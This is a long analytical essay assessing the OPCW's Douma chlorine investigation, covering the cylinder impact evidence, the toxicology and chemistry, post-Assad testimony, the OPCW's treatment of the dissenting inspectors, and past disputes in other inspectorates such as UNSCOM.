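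Henderson's argument starts from the principle that a falling object gains energy in proportion to the height of its fall. He modelled drops from at least 500 metres and found that a cylinder falling that far should have gone right through the roof at Location 2. Since it had not, he concluded that someone had most likely placed it in a hole that was already there. At Location 4, he could find no circumstances in which the deformed cylinder would fit through the hole with its valve intact, or in which it would then have bounced onto the bed.

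This understandably persuaded people. Two similar cylinders had each hit a concrete roof, but only one had gone through, and it had come to rest on a mattress.

The weak point in Henderson's assessment is the minimum drop height of 500 metres, for which he gave no justification, according to the OPCW report. The IIT's experts argued that his results should at best have led him to conclude that the cylinder, if it came from an aircraft, fell from lower than 500 metres. His results do not rule out that it fell.

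| Height of fall | Speed on impact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m (from a neighbouring building) | About 18 m/s | In trials, a replica cylinder landing flat did not break through a replica roof |
| 140–250 m | 50–60 m/s | In the IIT's simulations, a cylinder landing flat breaks through the roof at Location 4 |
| 500 m (Henderson's minimum) | Just under 100 m/s, ignoring air resistance | In Henderson's model, the cylinder goes right through the roof at Location 2 |
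| About 1,000 m | 125 m/s | In the simulations, the cylinder breaks the roof at Location 4 and damages the bedroom floor too |

A full cylinder moving at 55 metres per second has about as much energy as a one-tonne car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour. A fall from 500 metres would give it nearly three times as much energy as a fall from 175 metres, the height the IIT thought most consistent with both scenes.

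The Fact-Finding Mission's three experts had worked out similar figures in 2018. All three concluded that the cylinder at Location 2 had made the hole it was lying in. They could not agree on how far it had fallen, because the cylinder might have struck the wall above the terrace first and lost speed. For Location 4, the experts put the impact speed at 50 to 60 metres per second and the minimum height of the fall at 100 to 166 metres. But their reports were still not public in 2023, so outsiders know them only from the OPCW's summaries.

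In drop trials, two institutions dropped replica cylinders from 16 metres, roughly how far the tallest adjacent building rises above Location 4. The roof held, which rules out the idea that someone pushed the cylinder off that building. (At Location 2, no adjacent building was higher.) The trials did not include a drop from helicopter height. For that, the IIT relied on computer simulations of how reinforced concrete breaks, which it checked against published experiments.

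The team also had to explain why one cylinder landed nose-down and the other nearly flat. Crews sometimes fly Mi-8 and Mi-17 helicopters without their rear doors, and the IIT thinks someone pushed the cylinders out of the back, tail first. The fins then work like those of a dart and turn the nose towards the ground. The cylinder swings past that position and back, a little less each time. After a long fall the swinging would die away and the cylinder would always land nose-first, but after 175 metres it is still swinging. The IIT's trajectory expert simulated almost 80,000 drops. In two drops that were identical except for a four-degree difference in starting angle, one cylinder landed flat and the other nose-down. A single helicopter could therefore have dropped both cylinders in one flight over the city.

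A model this sensitive can produce a wide range of landings, so the match with the two scenes is weaker evidence than the number of simulations suggests. The IIT itself calls the result a "scientifically plausible explanation". The relation between height and speed is more reliable because it hardly depends on the starting angle, and it refutes Henderson's argument. It remains unclear whether the cylinder at Location 2 hit the wall first, and therefore exactly why it stopped where it did.

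The objection about the size of the hole is easier to answer. The cylinder and cradle together were originally about 167.5 centimetres long, slightly longer than the hole. But the impact bent the fins and tore the tail end of the cradle. Without the protruding part of the fins, the length was about 150 centimetres, including space for the valve behind the cradle's front plate.

The weakest part of the official reconstruction is its explanation of how the cylinder ended up on the bed. In the IIT's account, the cylinder lost most of its speed in the roof, hit the floor, bounced and landed on the bed facing the opposite way. A broken shower unit and the undamaged sides of a wardrobe fit this path, and the lack of a hole in the floor fits a slow impact. The experts called the sequence "possible" and "conceivable". The IIT adds that the cylinder was no less likely to land on the bed than anywhere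 else in the room. That is true of a random bounce, but it does not make the bounce itself likely.

The theory that someone placed the cylinders by hand has bigger problems. The IIT stresses how hard it would have been to carry such loads up several flights of stairs and through narrow openings, at two sites, under heavy shelling and without anyone noticing. This is a good but not decisive reason for doubt, since an empty cylinder would weigh much less and people do manage difficult things in wars. The physical traces are stronger evidence. At Location 2 the steel bars in the concrete had bent inward, and the damage did not look like it came from explosives or crowbars. The paint on the cylinder had a grid pattern that matched a mangled metal mesh on the terrace. It would be odd for a cylinder damaged elsewhere and then carried upstairs to have the imprint of that mesh.

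The case against the Syrian air force in particular comes mostly from flight records. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma from 17:40 until 19:04. Five took off from Dumayr airbase, about 32 kilometres away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and at least five were circling over the city between 19:10 and 19:38. Only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and the IIT had no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force was flying those helicopters. The IIT does not identify the source of the flight data, so readers have to take the data largely on trust.

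Earlier attacks also make a helicopter drop at Douma less surprising. In January 2026 the IIT reported that a Syrian helicopter under the control of the same elite unit, the Tiger Forces, had dropped a yellow chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people (OPCW, 2026). It had previously reached similar findings about attacks on Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018, two months before Douma. These cases are not fully independent evidence, however, because the same team investigated all of them.

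### The deaths at Location 2

The dissenters' best argument concerns how the victims died. Images showed bodies piled inside the rooms, apparently where people had collapsed, and many had foam around the mouth and nose. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson explains why those who wrote the first draft thought chlorine could not account for both facts. Robinson belongs to a group of OPCW critics that includes José Bustani, who sat on the Brussels panel.

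Chlorine injures the lungs, which can then fill with fluid and produce froth. This normally takes time, and people a few metres from the street would have used it to get out. A very high concentration can kill within minutes, but that leaves little time for a large amount of froth to form. A nerve agent such as sarin could explain both the rapid deaths and the froth, and Western officials had suggested one in April 2018. But the laboratories had found no nerve agent, even in samples from the victims.

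The three military toxicologists whom Whelan's group met in Germany had reportedly reached the same view, and even the OPCW participant who found the minutes misleading shared their doubts about chlorine. There is little doubt about what the experts thought, but their opinion was based on public videos and photographs, so how much weight it deserves is debatable.

The final report omitted the German consultation even from its timeline of the mission. It listed only the consultations of autumn 2018, and stated that it was "not currently possible to precisely link" the symptoms to a specific chemical. Robinson regards this wording as a way of keeping chlorine open as a possible cause. The wording is cautious and does not treat the symptoms as proof of chlorine, but readers could not learn from it that the OPCW had consulted experts who thought chlorine did not fit.

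The OPCW later acknowledged the omission during its legal dispute with Whelan. Maté quotes it as saying that the detailed toxicology information in Whelan's letters to the Director-General was Highly Protected and "was not included in the Final Report". The OPCW's point was that Whelan had put secret material in his letters. Maté presents the statement as a confession of censorship, but the OPCW did not explain in that sentence why it left the material out. The statement does confirm that Whelan had his facts right. If the later experts disagreed with the Germans, the OPCW could have reported both opinions without naming anyone.

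The IIT consulted a new toxicologist, who received anonymised accounts and data from 55 people and concluded that the accounts were consistent with the "rapid release of a high dosage of chlorine gas". The IIT estimated that the chlorine concentration at Location 2 was at least 1,000 parts per million, and noted that concentrations above 400 can kill within minutes.

It also obtained two computer models of how the gas would have spread. In the models, gas from the roof made the second floor deadly within 60 seconds and every floor deadly within three minutes, and it blocked the stairwell. Chlorine is 2.5 times heavier than air, so the usual advice in Syria was to head for higher ground in a chemical attack. Many people had probably followed that advice and climbed towards the gas.

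Maté argues that the toxicologist assessed only the accounts of selected witnesses and ignored the foam. This is overstated, because the OPCW report records that the expert also looked at videos and photographs, and it attributes the foam to acids that form when chlorine meets moisture in the body. But Maté is right that the expert's stated conclusion concerns the accounts. The IIT does not explain how people who died within minutes came to have so much foam, or why the German toxicologists were wrong.

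Robinson complains that the IIT gives no source for the figure of 1,000 parts per million and few details of its gas models. The criticism is fair because the explanation of the rapid deaths depends on both. He also points out that the basement opened only onto the street, so people sheltering there would have had to go outside and then back into a building full of an irritating gas. The IIT's explanation, a reconstruction that may well be correct, is that bombs were falling and people were following the usual drill.

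Some smaller questions remain. The IIT lists constricted pupils among the signs visible in the videos but does not explain them, although a US official told CNN in 2018 that chlorine does not cause this symptom. The Fact-Finding Mission itself described the foam in its final report as thicker and more persistent than usual, and noted that some victims had none while others very close by did. Robinson suggests that someone might have added the foam to make the scene look like a nerve agent attack. He offers pictures of foam that was still stiff the next day, but no evidence that anyone applied it.

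The IIT accepts that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine and that they may be inconclusive on their own. It argues that they fit chlorine exposure when considered with the chemical evidence, the position of the bodies and the damage to the cylinder.

Any other explanation has to account for the bodies. The 43 dead were 7 men, 17 women, 9 boys and 10 girls. Witnesses and medical staff reported no wounds from blows or shrapnel, and the IIT saw none in the verified images. Rescuers were carrying out bodies in full rigor mortis in the early hours of 8 April, which means the deaths occurred no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. To stage the scene, someone would have needed the bodies of dozens of people, mostly women and children, who had died very recently without visible injury. Maté himself calls the deaths unexplained. The toxicologists found a real anomaly in the chlorine account,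 but it does not amount to evidence of staging.

### The chemistry

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, and the inspectors did not reach the buildings until two weeks after the attack. The laboratories therefore looked for compounds that form when chlorine reacts with organic material such as wood or paint. Chlorine atoms attach to some of the molecules in the material, and the resulting compounds can last much longer than the gas.

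But bleach can do the same thing, as Whelan had argued. The Fact-Finding Mission's term "reactive chlorine" covers both chlorine gas and the active ingredient in bleach. The trace levels he stressed could not settle the matter either, because amounts that small might come from household cleaning or might be what remained of a large release after two weeks.

The IIT's chemist, who was new to the case, focused on which compounds were present and where. The most important were phenols, a family of compounds found in concrete and other materials. Chlorine atoms attach to a phenol molecule one at a time, and a fourth is much harder to add than the first three. Bleach and chlorine gas can both produce trichlorophenol, which has three chlorine atoms. According to the OPCW report, only the gas is reactive enough to add a fourth and make tetrachlorophenol, and only at high concentrations.

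A laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the cylinder at Location 2. An unnamed third party, not the inspectors, had collected the sample on 8 April 2018. It reached a laboratory on 24 July, though the IIT says it could reconstruct who had held it in between. This sample alone would leave good reason for doubt, but laboratories also found tetrachlorophenol in a pillow cover and paint chips that the inspectors had taken from the bedroom at Location 4.

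Some pesticides whose main ingredient is pentachlorophenol contain tetrachlorophenol as an impurity, but the laboratories found no pentachlorophenol. They also found no reportable levels of chlorinated phenols in a control sample of concrete from 20 metres west of the entrance to Location 2. One control sample is limited evidence of the background level in a whole neighbourhood, but it agrees with the other results.

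Wood samples provide separate evidence of chlorine gas. Wood from a water tank support in the basement of Location 2 and from the bed at Location 4 contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, which forms when chlorine reacts with a substance in conifers. The IIT's chemist concluded that chlorine gas is the only chemical that by itself produces both compounds. Scientists first learned of this combination through the Douma investigation.

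One laboratory tested how much chlorine the wood had already absorbed. It exposed pieces from the inspectors' samples to concentrated chlorine gas and measured how much more trichlorophenol formed. The amount rose fivefold in the most heavily exposed samples and a hundredfold in the least exposed, because most of the material in the heavily exposed samples had already reacted. At Location 2, wood from floor level had taken up more chlorine than wood from about two metres up, as one would expect with a gas heavier than air.

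This partly answers Whelan's point about trace levels, because it shows that a small measured amount can follow a large exposure. But the IIT ranks the samples in its chemistry chapter and does not give the concentrations in parts per billion, so readers still cannot check the main figures in the original dispute.

Two other pieces of evidence do not depend on those figures. A forensic laboratory examined a copper wire that hung from the ceiling at Location 2 and found that its green coating matched the effect of chlorine gas, not of ordinary corrosion. A video filmed about an hour after the attack also shows frost on the cylinder there. When a compressed liquid escapes and turns into gas, it cools the metal around it, so moisture from the air can freeze on the outside. The temperature that evening was about 23 degrees Celsius, so an empty cylinder carried upstairs would not have frosted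 over.

The IIT then considered whether someone could have faked the results with bleach. At Location 2 the most heavily chlorinated phenols were near the cylinder and the least chlorinated were on the street. Anyone faking this pattern would have had to prepare solutions of different strengths and apply each in the right place. At Location 4 they would have had to treat the walls repeatedly and soak the fabrics, and the alkaline bleach would probably have washed out most of the chlorinated phenols. For the wood they would have had to apply acid or bleach, wait, rinse thoroughly and then apply the other. They would have had to do all this without knowing which objects the inspectors would sample, and to reproduce a chemical signature in wood that scientists had not yet described.

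This makes staging with bleach very unlikely. The argument is weaker where the IIT claims that bleach cannot produce tetrachlorophenol. The IIT bases this claim on the known chemistry and the lack of any documented case, and it describes no experiment that tried bleach on similar concrete or cloth. Such an experiment would have taken little work compared with simulating 80,000 trajectories.

The chemical evidence also cannot show how the gas arrived. If someone had carried a full cylinder upstairs and broken the valve, the chlorine would have left the same compounds in the wood and concrete. Excluding that possibility requires the evidence from the roofs and the cylinders. Together, the two kinds of evidence make staging unlikely, because anyone who faked the scene would have had to release real chlorine and reproduce the marks of a fall.

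Whelan did not have much of this evidence in June 2018. The third-party concrete sample had not reached a laboratory, nobody had analysed the copper wire, and the first engineering study was months away. His position that the OPCW could not yet draw a conclusion was reasonable at the time. The view that nothing learned since then makes a difference is harder to defend. Robinson's group sent member states a long critique of the OPCW's Douma reports in 2023, and at the Security Council Brazil asked the OPCW to respond. According to Robinson, it had not done so when he wrote his article. A detailed public reply that included the concentrations and gas models could settle several of the remaining arguments.

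### Evidence since the fall of Assad

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, people in Douma could talk about the attack more freely. Later that month, two doctors and a nurse who had treated victims there told the news agency AFP that the authorities had forced them to lie to investigators (The New Arab, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, 2024). They said security officials had summoned them to Damascus soon after the attack. One doctor, Hassan Oyoun, said his interrogator had a gun on the table, pointed at him. The other, Mohammed al-Hanash, said officials told him they knew where his family was.

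The three then denied that there had been a chemical attack and blamed the cases of suffocation on dust and smoke. They said the authorities made them record their interview with the Fact-Finding Mission at a hotel in Damascus, either with devices in their pockets or on their phones. Later that April they travelled to The Hague, where they expected to testify in private but found themselves in an open session for OPCW members.

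Syria and Russia had relied on testimony like this to argue that the hospital footage was fake, and the medics' retraction removes much of its value. The retraction also fits the IIT's 2023 statement that it had received reliable reports of threats against medical staff. Some caution is still warranted, because under the new government it is safer to accuse Assad than to defend him. But the medics are named people who describe specific events, and their new account agrees with physical evidence that the OPCW had already published. The World's *Survivors of Assad regime’s chemical attacks are demanding justice — and support* (2025) found other residents of Douma who said they had still seen no real justice.

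OPCW inspectors have returned to Syria as well, with the new government's cooperation. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that from March 2025 to May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that in July the OPCW restored the voting rights Syria had lost in 2021. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

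These discoveries show that Assad's government had hidden part of its arsenal, which makes its denials about Douma less credible. They do not show what happened there, because bombs and rockets made for chemical warfare are different from industrial chlorine cylinders. A discovery of 75 undeclared cylinders in the Aleppo area might have been more relevant, but the cylinders disappeared from the site after someone reported them to the OPCW. Syria opened an investigation.

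The documents may prove more useful. In early 2026 the Syrian authorities gave the OPCW 37 boxes of papers, three of which alone held more than 7,500 pages. They also offered to help investigators reach witnesses and sites, and the OPCW planned interviews and field visits for June. If the work extends to Douma, the IIT could enter the two buildings, though eight years have passed and the cylinders are no longer there. A flight log or an order from Dumayr airbase for the evening of 7 April 2018 would be stronger evidence than another simulation.

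## Did the OPCW treat the dissenting inspectors fairly?

Whether the OPCW treated Henderson and Whelan fairly does not depend on whether they were right about the evidence. Henderson was probably wrong about the cylinders, and Whelan was right that the final report left things out. But it would be unfair to punish an inspector without telling him the charges, even if he was wrong about the evidence. An inspector who gives secret files to people with no authority to see them also breaks the rules, even if he is right.

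The OPCW had good reason to investigate, and its evidence that Henderson mishandled secret files is strong. Its case against Whelan was weaker, and a tribunal has since set aside his punishment because the OPCW denied him due process. Long before the ruling, Henderson had asked for a technical meeting with the FFM's experts and Whelan had asked to meet the Director-General, but neither got a meeting.

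### The confidentiality inquiry

Arias opened the inquiry in July 2019, two months after Henderson's study appeared online, and put his Deputy Director-General in charge. The deputy told member states that two outside investigators had helped and that the resulting report went to Arias (OPCW, 2020). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* calls this an "independent, external investigation". That description fits the two investigators, but they worked for Arias's own deputy.

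Over seven months, the investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and some outsiders, and reviewed email records. Henderson refused to take part. He did not answer when the OPCW offered to bring him to The Hague, at its own expense, to comment on the draft report. Whelan received the same offer but set conditions. According to al-bab, when he was invited to an interview earlier, he had replied with questions and demands about the inquiry's procedure and scope. The OPCW recorded both men as refusing to cooperate.

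The best evidence against Henderson came from a USB drive he had given to two university professors helping with his study. He had said it held only public material, but the OPCW reported that a forensic analysis found documents and images on it that were Highly Protected at the time. He had also met the professors abroad twice while on leave and exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account.

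This finding does not depend on anyone's memory or on whether Henderson belonged to the FFM. Even a full member would have needed the Director-General's express permission to give such files to outsiders. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW asked why Henderson's sharing was a breach when the FFM had itself shared material with three outside experts. The OPCW replied, convincingly, that it had authorised the FFM's sharing and protected the files. The inquiry also claimed that Henderson misled the professors by telling them the OPCW had officially engaged them. That claim is less clear-cut, given the written authorisation he later obtained.

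The findings against Whelan were vaguer. The investigators concluded that after leaving the OPCW he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information, and that some of them had no need to know it. They also listed several things that look suspicious but are not breaches in themselves. He knew about Henderson's study before it appeared online, and a month before it appeared he had pointed a staff member to a critical article on the same website. He had also written to the Director-General to challenge the final report. The investigators took this as a sign that he wanted "continued access to and influence on the Douma investigation", although writing to the head of the organisation is a very discreet way to complain.

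They also noted that in August 2019 Whelan had tried to get staff to "join his campaign". Whelan says this refers to his email to the two colleagues from the trip to Germany. Those colleagues had met the toxicologists themselves, so he was not revealing a secret to them.

The inquiry did not establish who had leaked the study, and both men deny leaking it. Henderson refused to name the colleagues he had shown it to, and the professors also had drafts, so quite a few people could have passed it on. Syria asked whether the leaker might still work at the OPCW, but the OPCW did not address this in its reply.

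The investigators nevertheless called both men's breaches serious and "deliberate and premeditated". Their one paragraph of reasoning is almost entirely about Henderson's study, which they describe as an unauthorised personal document that people had misused to attack the OPCW's credibility. Whelan had not written the study, and the damage to the OPCW's credibility came from the study's publication, which the investigators could not attribute to either man.

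Oddly, the OPCW's published report leaves out the strongest case against Whelan. It does not mention his meeting in Brussels in October 2019 or the documents that WikiLeaks released afterwards. The Courage Foundation's *Panel Criticizes ‘Unacceptable Practices’ in the OPCW’s investigation* describes a presentation that included internal emails and draft reports. Whitaker thinks this looked like a flagrant breach of the confidentiality rules, and that seems right.

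The planned remedies all concerned confidentiality. Staff would get more training on it and sign a statement about their obligations every year. The OPCW would review its confidentiality policy, compare it with the practice of six other international organisations, and consider adding new duties to its code of conduct. The report contains no proposal for a new way for staff to raise a scientific disagreement, although both men had tried to do so internally before anything leaked. The OPCW was already rewriting its rules for staff, so this would have been a natural time to add one, even if it was arguably outside the remit of a confidentiality inquiry.

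### "Not whistleblowers"

The OPCW told Syria that the inquiry's scope "was not to assess the content of the information". The investigators therefore did not examine whether Henderson and Whelan were right about Douma.

Arias went much further when he presented their findings on 6 February 2020. He told member states that the two "are not whistleblowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and he called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". He may have had other grounds, and later evidence largely supported him on the cylinders. But the inquiry he was presenting provided no grounds for these statements, and the OPCW had not publicly answered the toxicologists' doubts.

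His argument about the word "whistleblower" is also weak, because people can report wrongdoing in good faith and be mistaken. A better objection would have been that much of the dispute was ordinary scientific disagreement, but Whelan alleged more than that. He says he wrote to Arias to expose impropriety and bias in the investigation, whether or not there had been a chemical attack. Henderson took a file of concerns to the internal oversight office. The word describes what they did inside the OPCW reasonably well, though that does not excuse the USB drive.

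The inspectors replied in letters to Arias, which Maté published in *Whistleblowers Confront OPCW Leadership's Attacks & Cover-up in Douma*. Henderson asked why two senior team leaders with "impeccable records" would suddenly "go rogue", and promised to accept whatever a proper scientific process established. Whelan wrote, "Something had gone wrong inside the OPCW sir. And we wanted you to know." *New OPCW whistleblower slams 'abhorrent mistreatment' of Douma investigators* also quotes him reworking Arias's phrase to say that the inspectors "could never accept that a scientific investigation is not backed by science".

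The two inspectors' good records are a fair answer to the way the OPCW had described them, although a good record does not make someone right about a cylinder. The inquiry report mentions that the OPCW had rehired both men "at a lower level" than before. Maté objects that an OPCW document from February 2018 still calls Henderson an Inspection Team Leader. Both statements may be true, since someone's grade can differ from their role on a particular mission, but it is hard to see why either man's grade belonged in a report on confidentiality.

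The report also repeats that Henderson was not a member of the FFM. Syria responded that the OPCW had sent it a notification on 27 April 2018 adding him to the team. Syria had obvious reasons to exaggerate his role, but it was describing a document that the OPCW could easily check. The OPCW answered only that Whelan had been a member of the FFM and Henderson had not.

It was similarly evasive about the inspectors' meeting with American officials in July 2018. It explained that the Executive Council had asked states to give the FFM any relevant information, and that the FFM met with states on that basis. This reasonably justifies holding such a meeting, but it does not address the complaint that the Americans had pressed the inspectors to reach a particular conclusion.

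Some managers were kinder in private. Consortium News' *OPCW Execs Praised Whistleblower & Criticized Syria Cover-up, Leaks Reveal* (2020) reports on leaked emails in which OPCW executives praised Whelan. Maté also obtained an email from a former senior official who called their years at the OPCW the most stressful of their life and feared for their family's safety. The official is anonymous and seems to have feared outside powers more than they feared OPCW managers, so the email is some evidence of the atmosphere but little evidence of how the OPCW treated Whelan and Henderson.

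### The tribunal ruling

Arias had censured Whelan and barred him for life from working for the OPCW. Whelan challenged this at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, a court that hears disputes between international organisations and their staff.

Whelan won his case at the tribunal. Almassian writes in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that it set aside two OPCW decisions against him, from 2020 and 2022, because the OPCW had punished him without first properly informing him of the charges. The second decision was presumably the rejection of an internal appeal. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, which compensate for harm other than financial loss, and €2,000 in costs. Whitaker notes that Whelan had initially asked for €350,000. The judgment went almost unnoticed for about six months, until Maté published an article by Whelan on 30 April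 2026.

These accounts of the ruling all come from writers who had already taken a side. Almassian and Maté support Whelan, and Whitaker has argued against his claims for years. They agree on the outcome and the reason for it, so those details are probably reliable.

Whelan and Whitaker disagree about what the ruling means. Whelan says it vindicated him and the people who stood by the inspectors, and confirmed that the OPCW had targeted the inspectors with spurious charges. Whitaker stresses that the case was about disciplinary procedure, not whether Whelan was right about Douma. Whitaker is correct that the tribunal did not settle the dispute over the Douma evidence, as Almassian also acknowledges.

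But because the OPCW did not tell Whelan exactly which disclosures it objected to, the investigators could easily have got things wrong. Had he known, he could have argued that a particular colleague already had the information, or that a manager had asked him for it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether he broke the confidentiality rules. It also makes his questions about procedure look more reasonable than they did in 2020, when the OPCW treated them as a refusal to cooperate.

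The way the treaty distributes power made a fair process harder. Arias both opened the investigation and decided the punishment, although he had received Whelan's letters and publicly defended the report they criticised. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* provides for a separate commission, appointed by the member states, but only for breaches involving both a state and the OPCW. Whelan had to wait about six years for a decision from a body that Arias did not run.

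It is unclear whether the OPCW must now withdraw the inquiry report. Whitaker says the tribunal appears to have called for this, and he found the report still on the OPCW's website in 2026. Maté mentions only an instruction to withdraw the decision against Whelan. Even if the tribunal required only that, the OPCW should at least add a note to the report telling readers that the process behind its findings against "Inspector B" was defective. That would now be up to Sabrina Dallafior, who was Director-General by October 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

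The ruling applies only to Whelan. The inquiry's findings against Henderson, including those about the USB drive, still stand.

### What the OPCW admitted

The OPCW's statement that its final report left out the toxicologists' information also came from the tribunal case, but it does not explain the omission. The FFM may have thought that its later consultations had superseded the German one, or it may have found the information awkward. It may also have been protecting secret information, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Laboratory analyses of samples are normally Highly Protected too, and the FFM still published its conclusions from them.

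Maté (2026) reports in *'Highly Protected'* that the OPCW accused Whelan, among other things, of acting improperly by sending the two letters to Director-General Arias at all, because they contained Highly Protected details. But Arias was the official responsible for protecting that information, and the Chief of Cabinet had suggested that Whelan write the second letter. The OPCW may have had a legitimate worry about how he sent the letters, or about a former employee still having such details. Even so, an inspector cannot explain what is missing from a report without describing it, so if describing it to the Director-General is a breach, he has no safe way to complain.

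Whelan says the case also proved that managers refused to engage with him, since the OPCW itself submitted the email with Arias's instruction not to. That email dates from August 2019, when the inquiry was under way. Arias would have to decide on any punishment, so he had a proper reason to avoid private contact with a suspect. This does not explain why Whelan's first letter, sent in March, went unanswered for more than ten weeks.

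The two sides disagree even about small things. The OPCW told the tribunal that in July 2018 Whelan came to the FFM's offices every day, demanding to see member states' questions about the interim report and the team leader's answers, but Whelan says he asked once.

### Did the inspectors have a right to attach their dissent?

The OPCW faulted both men for taking their objections to the wrong people. That criticism would be stronger if the rules had given them a proper way to record a disagreement. Whelan believed the rules did when he asked in June 2018 to attach his differing observations, and the Brussels panel later called this "a right explicitly conferred on inspectors".

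Under paragraph 62 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors must prepare a confidential factual report within ten days of an inspection. "Differing observations made by inspectors may be attached to the report."

"Explicitly" is too strong. Paragraph 62 of Part II provides only that differing observations "may be attached", without specifying who decides. The wording is firmer elsewhere in Part II. Inspectors "shall have the right" to interview staff at a site, look at records and have photographs taken, and under paragraph 63 the inspected state's comments "shall be annexed". The better reading is probably that a team leader cannot simply refuse to attach differing observations, since the sentence would otherwise be pointless, but this is an inference. It is also unclear how far "observations" covers disagreements about interpretation,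 which made up much of Whelan's email and nearly all of Henderson's study.

A differing observation would not have reached the public in any case. The report goes to the inspected state and then to the Director-General, who must inform the Executive Council if uncertainties remain that nobody can resolve, so Syria would have read Whelan's objections.

It is harder to say whether paragraph 62 applied to the FFM at all. Paragraph 66 extends Part II to "all inspections conducted pursuant to this Convention", unless the rules for a particular type of inspection differ. Part XI of the same annex has separate rules for investigating alleged chemical attacks, but they cover only investigations started under Article IX or X of the treaty, usually at a member state's request. The FFM did not start under either article. The OPCW bases it on the Director-General's general authority to uphold the treaty's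 purpose, backed by decisions of the Executive Council, a UN Security Council resolution and Syria's consent.

| | Ordinary inspection (Part II) | Investigation of alleged use (Part XI) | Fact-Finding Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The Convention's inspection rules | Article IX or X | Director-General's general authority, with Syria's consent |
| Deadline for final report | 10 days after the inspection | 30 days after the team returns | None; the team reports when it finishes |
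| Readers | Inspected state and Director-General | Executive Council and all member states | Member states, the UN Security Council and the public |
| Differing observations | "May be attached" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If the OPCW had investigated Douma under Part XI, Whelan would have had a good case. Part XI does not mention differing observations, so it does not conflict with the sentence about them in paragraph 62, which should still apply. Part XI even describes its own rules as "additional provisions".

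The case is weaker for the FFM. Its terms of reference, reproduced in a note by the Director-General (OPCW, 2015), predate Douma and name five other places, though they let the team ask for access to more. They copy much of Part XI almost word for word, including the right to visit hospitals and refugee camps, but not its rules on reports. Their only provision on reporting is that the team will report to the Director-General. They also grant the team the immunities listed in Part II. That would seem unnecessary if Part II already applied, but the same clause also covers UN staff, who would have needed the immunities spelled out anyway.

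The same note commits the FFM to following "the standard methods of inquiry" under the Convention, which is some evidence that it was an ordinary inspection. But that phrase most naturally refers to how inspectors gather evidence, not to what they may attach to a report.

The OPCW's practice is the best evidence that paragraph 62 did not apply. The FFM took almost a year to finish its Douma report. The OPCW also publishes all FFM reports on its website, which would break paragraph 62's confidentiality rule if that paragraph governed the FFM. Whelan probably had no enforceable right to attach his observations, and Henderson's position was worse because the OPCW did not accept that he was on the team.

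The terms of reference did not prohibit inspectors from attaching a dissent to the report. The Brussels panel appealed to the "spirit of the Convention" when it asked the OPCW to let all the Douma inspectors present their differing observations to member states. Syria made a similar proposal for an open debate, but only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported it, according to Al-Bab. But the Director-General had set up the Fact-Finding Mission on general authority, and could presumably have let its members attach a dissent on the same basis, without asking for a vote.

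## What do disputes in other inspectorates show?

The critics of the Douma report thought that OPCW managers had leaned towards the conclusion Washington wanted. Four earlier disputes became public between 1998 and 2009. In these, people accused inspectorates of being too lenient with Iraq or Iran, or of spying for the United States. One dispute helped to close an inspectorate, and another ended with governments dismissing the head of the OPCW.

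### UNSCOM and Iraq, 1998–1999

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council would lift its main sanctions only when this work was complete, so UNSCOM's findings mattered a great deal to Iraq. About 40 governments contributed staff.

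Iraq kept moving and hiding material, so UNSCOM set up a unit to investigate the concealment. The unit's leader, former US Marine intelligence officer Scott Ritter, resigned on 26 August 1998, three weeks after Iraq halted disarmament inspections. According to Miller (1998), in *American Inspector on Iraq Quits*, Ritter released his resignation letter to push the United States and the UN back towards a tougher line. Ritter said the Clinton administration had tried at least seven times since the previous November to delay or stop an investigation or block a line of inquiry. In the letter, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Profound New Deadlock in Iraq* (1998) quotes at length, he called the Security Council a "witting partner" in Iraq's strategy of weakening UNSCOM.

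The administration denied that its policy had changed, but American officials had already acknowledged part of Ritter's charge. Miller reports that a week earlier they had said the United States and Britain privately urged UNSCOM's Australian head, Richard Butler, to stop trying to hold surprise inspections in Baghdad. The day after the resignation, Butler told reporters that claims of undue American pressure were "utterly false". In the United Nations' *Press Briefing by UNSCOM Executive Chairman* (1998), he said that many governments gave him their views and that he alone made the operational decisions.

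So the two men mainly disagreed about whether the calls from Washington were advice or pressure. The difference was small, because UNSCOM depended on American intelligence and the threat of American force. Arms Control Today's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation* cites a Washington Post report that in March 1998 Butler refused Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's suggestion to keep Ritter off upcoming inspections. Washington and London then reportedly withdrew crucial intelligence support.

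Butler accepted the resignation with regret and described Ritter's letter as the strongly held views of a man of integrity. He was much harsher a year later in an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*. He said Ritter had claimed to be in rooms where he had not been and had described a meeting between Butler and Albright in Bahrain that never took place. The FBI was looking into whether Ritter had improperly shared intelligence with Israel. Ritter confirmed the inquiry but denied any wrongdoing.

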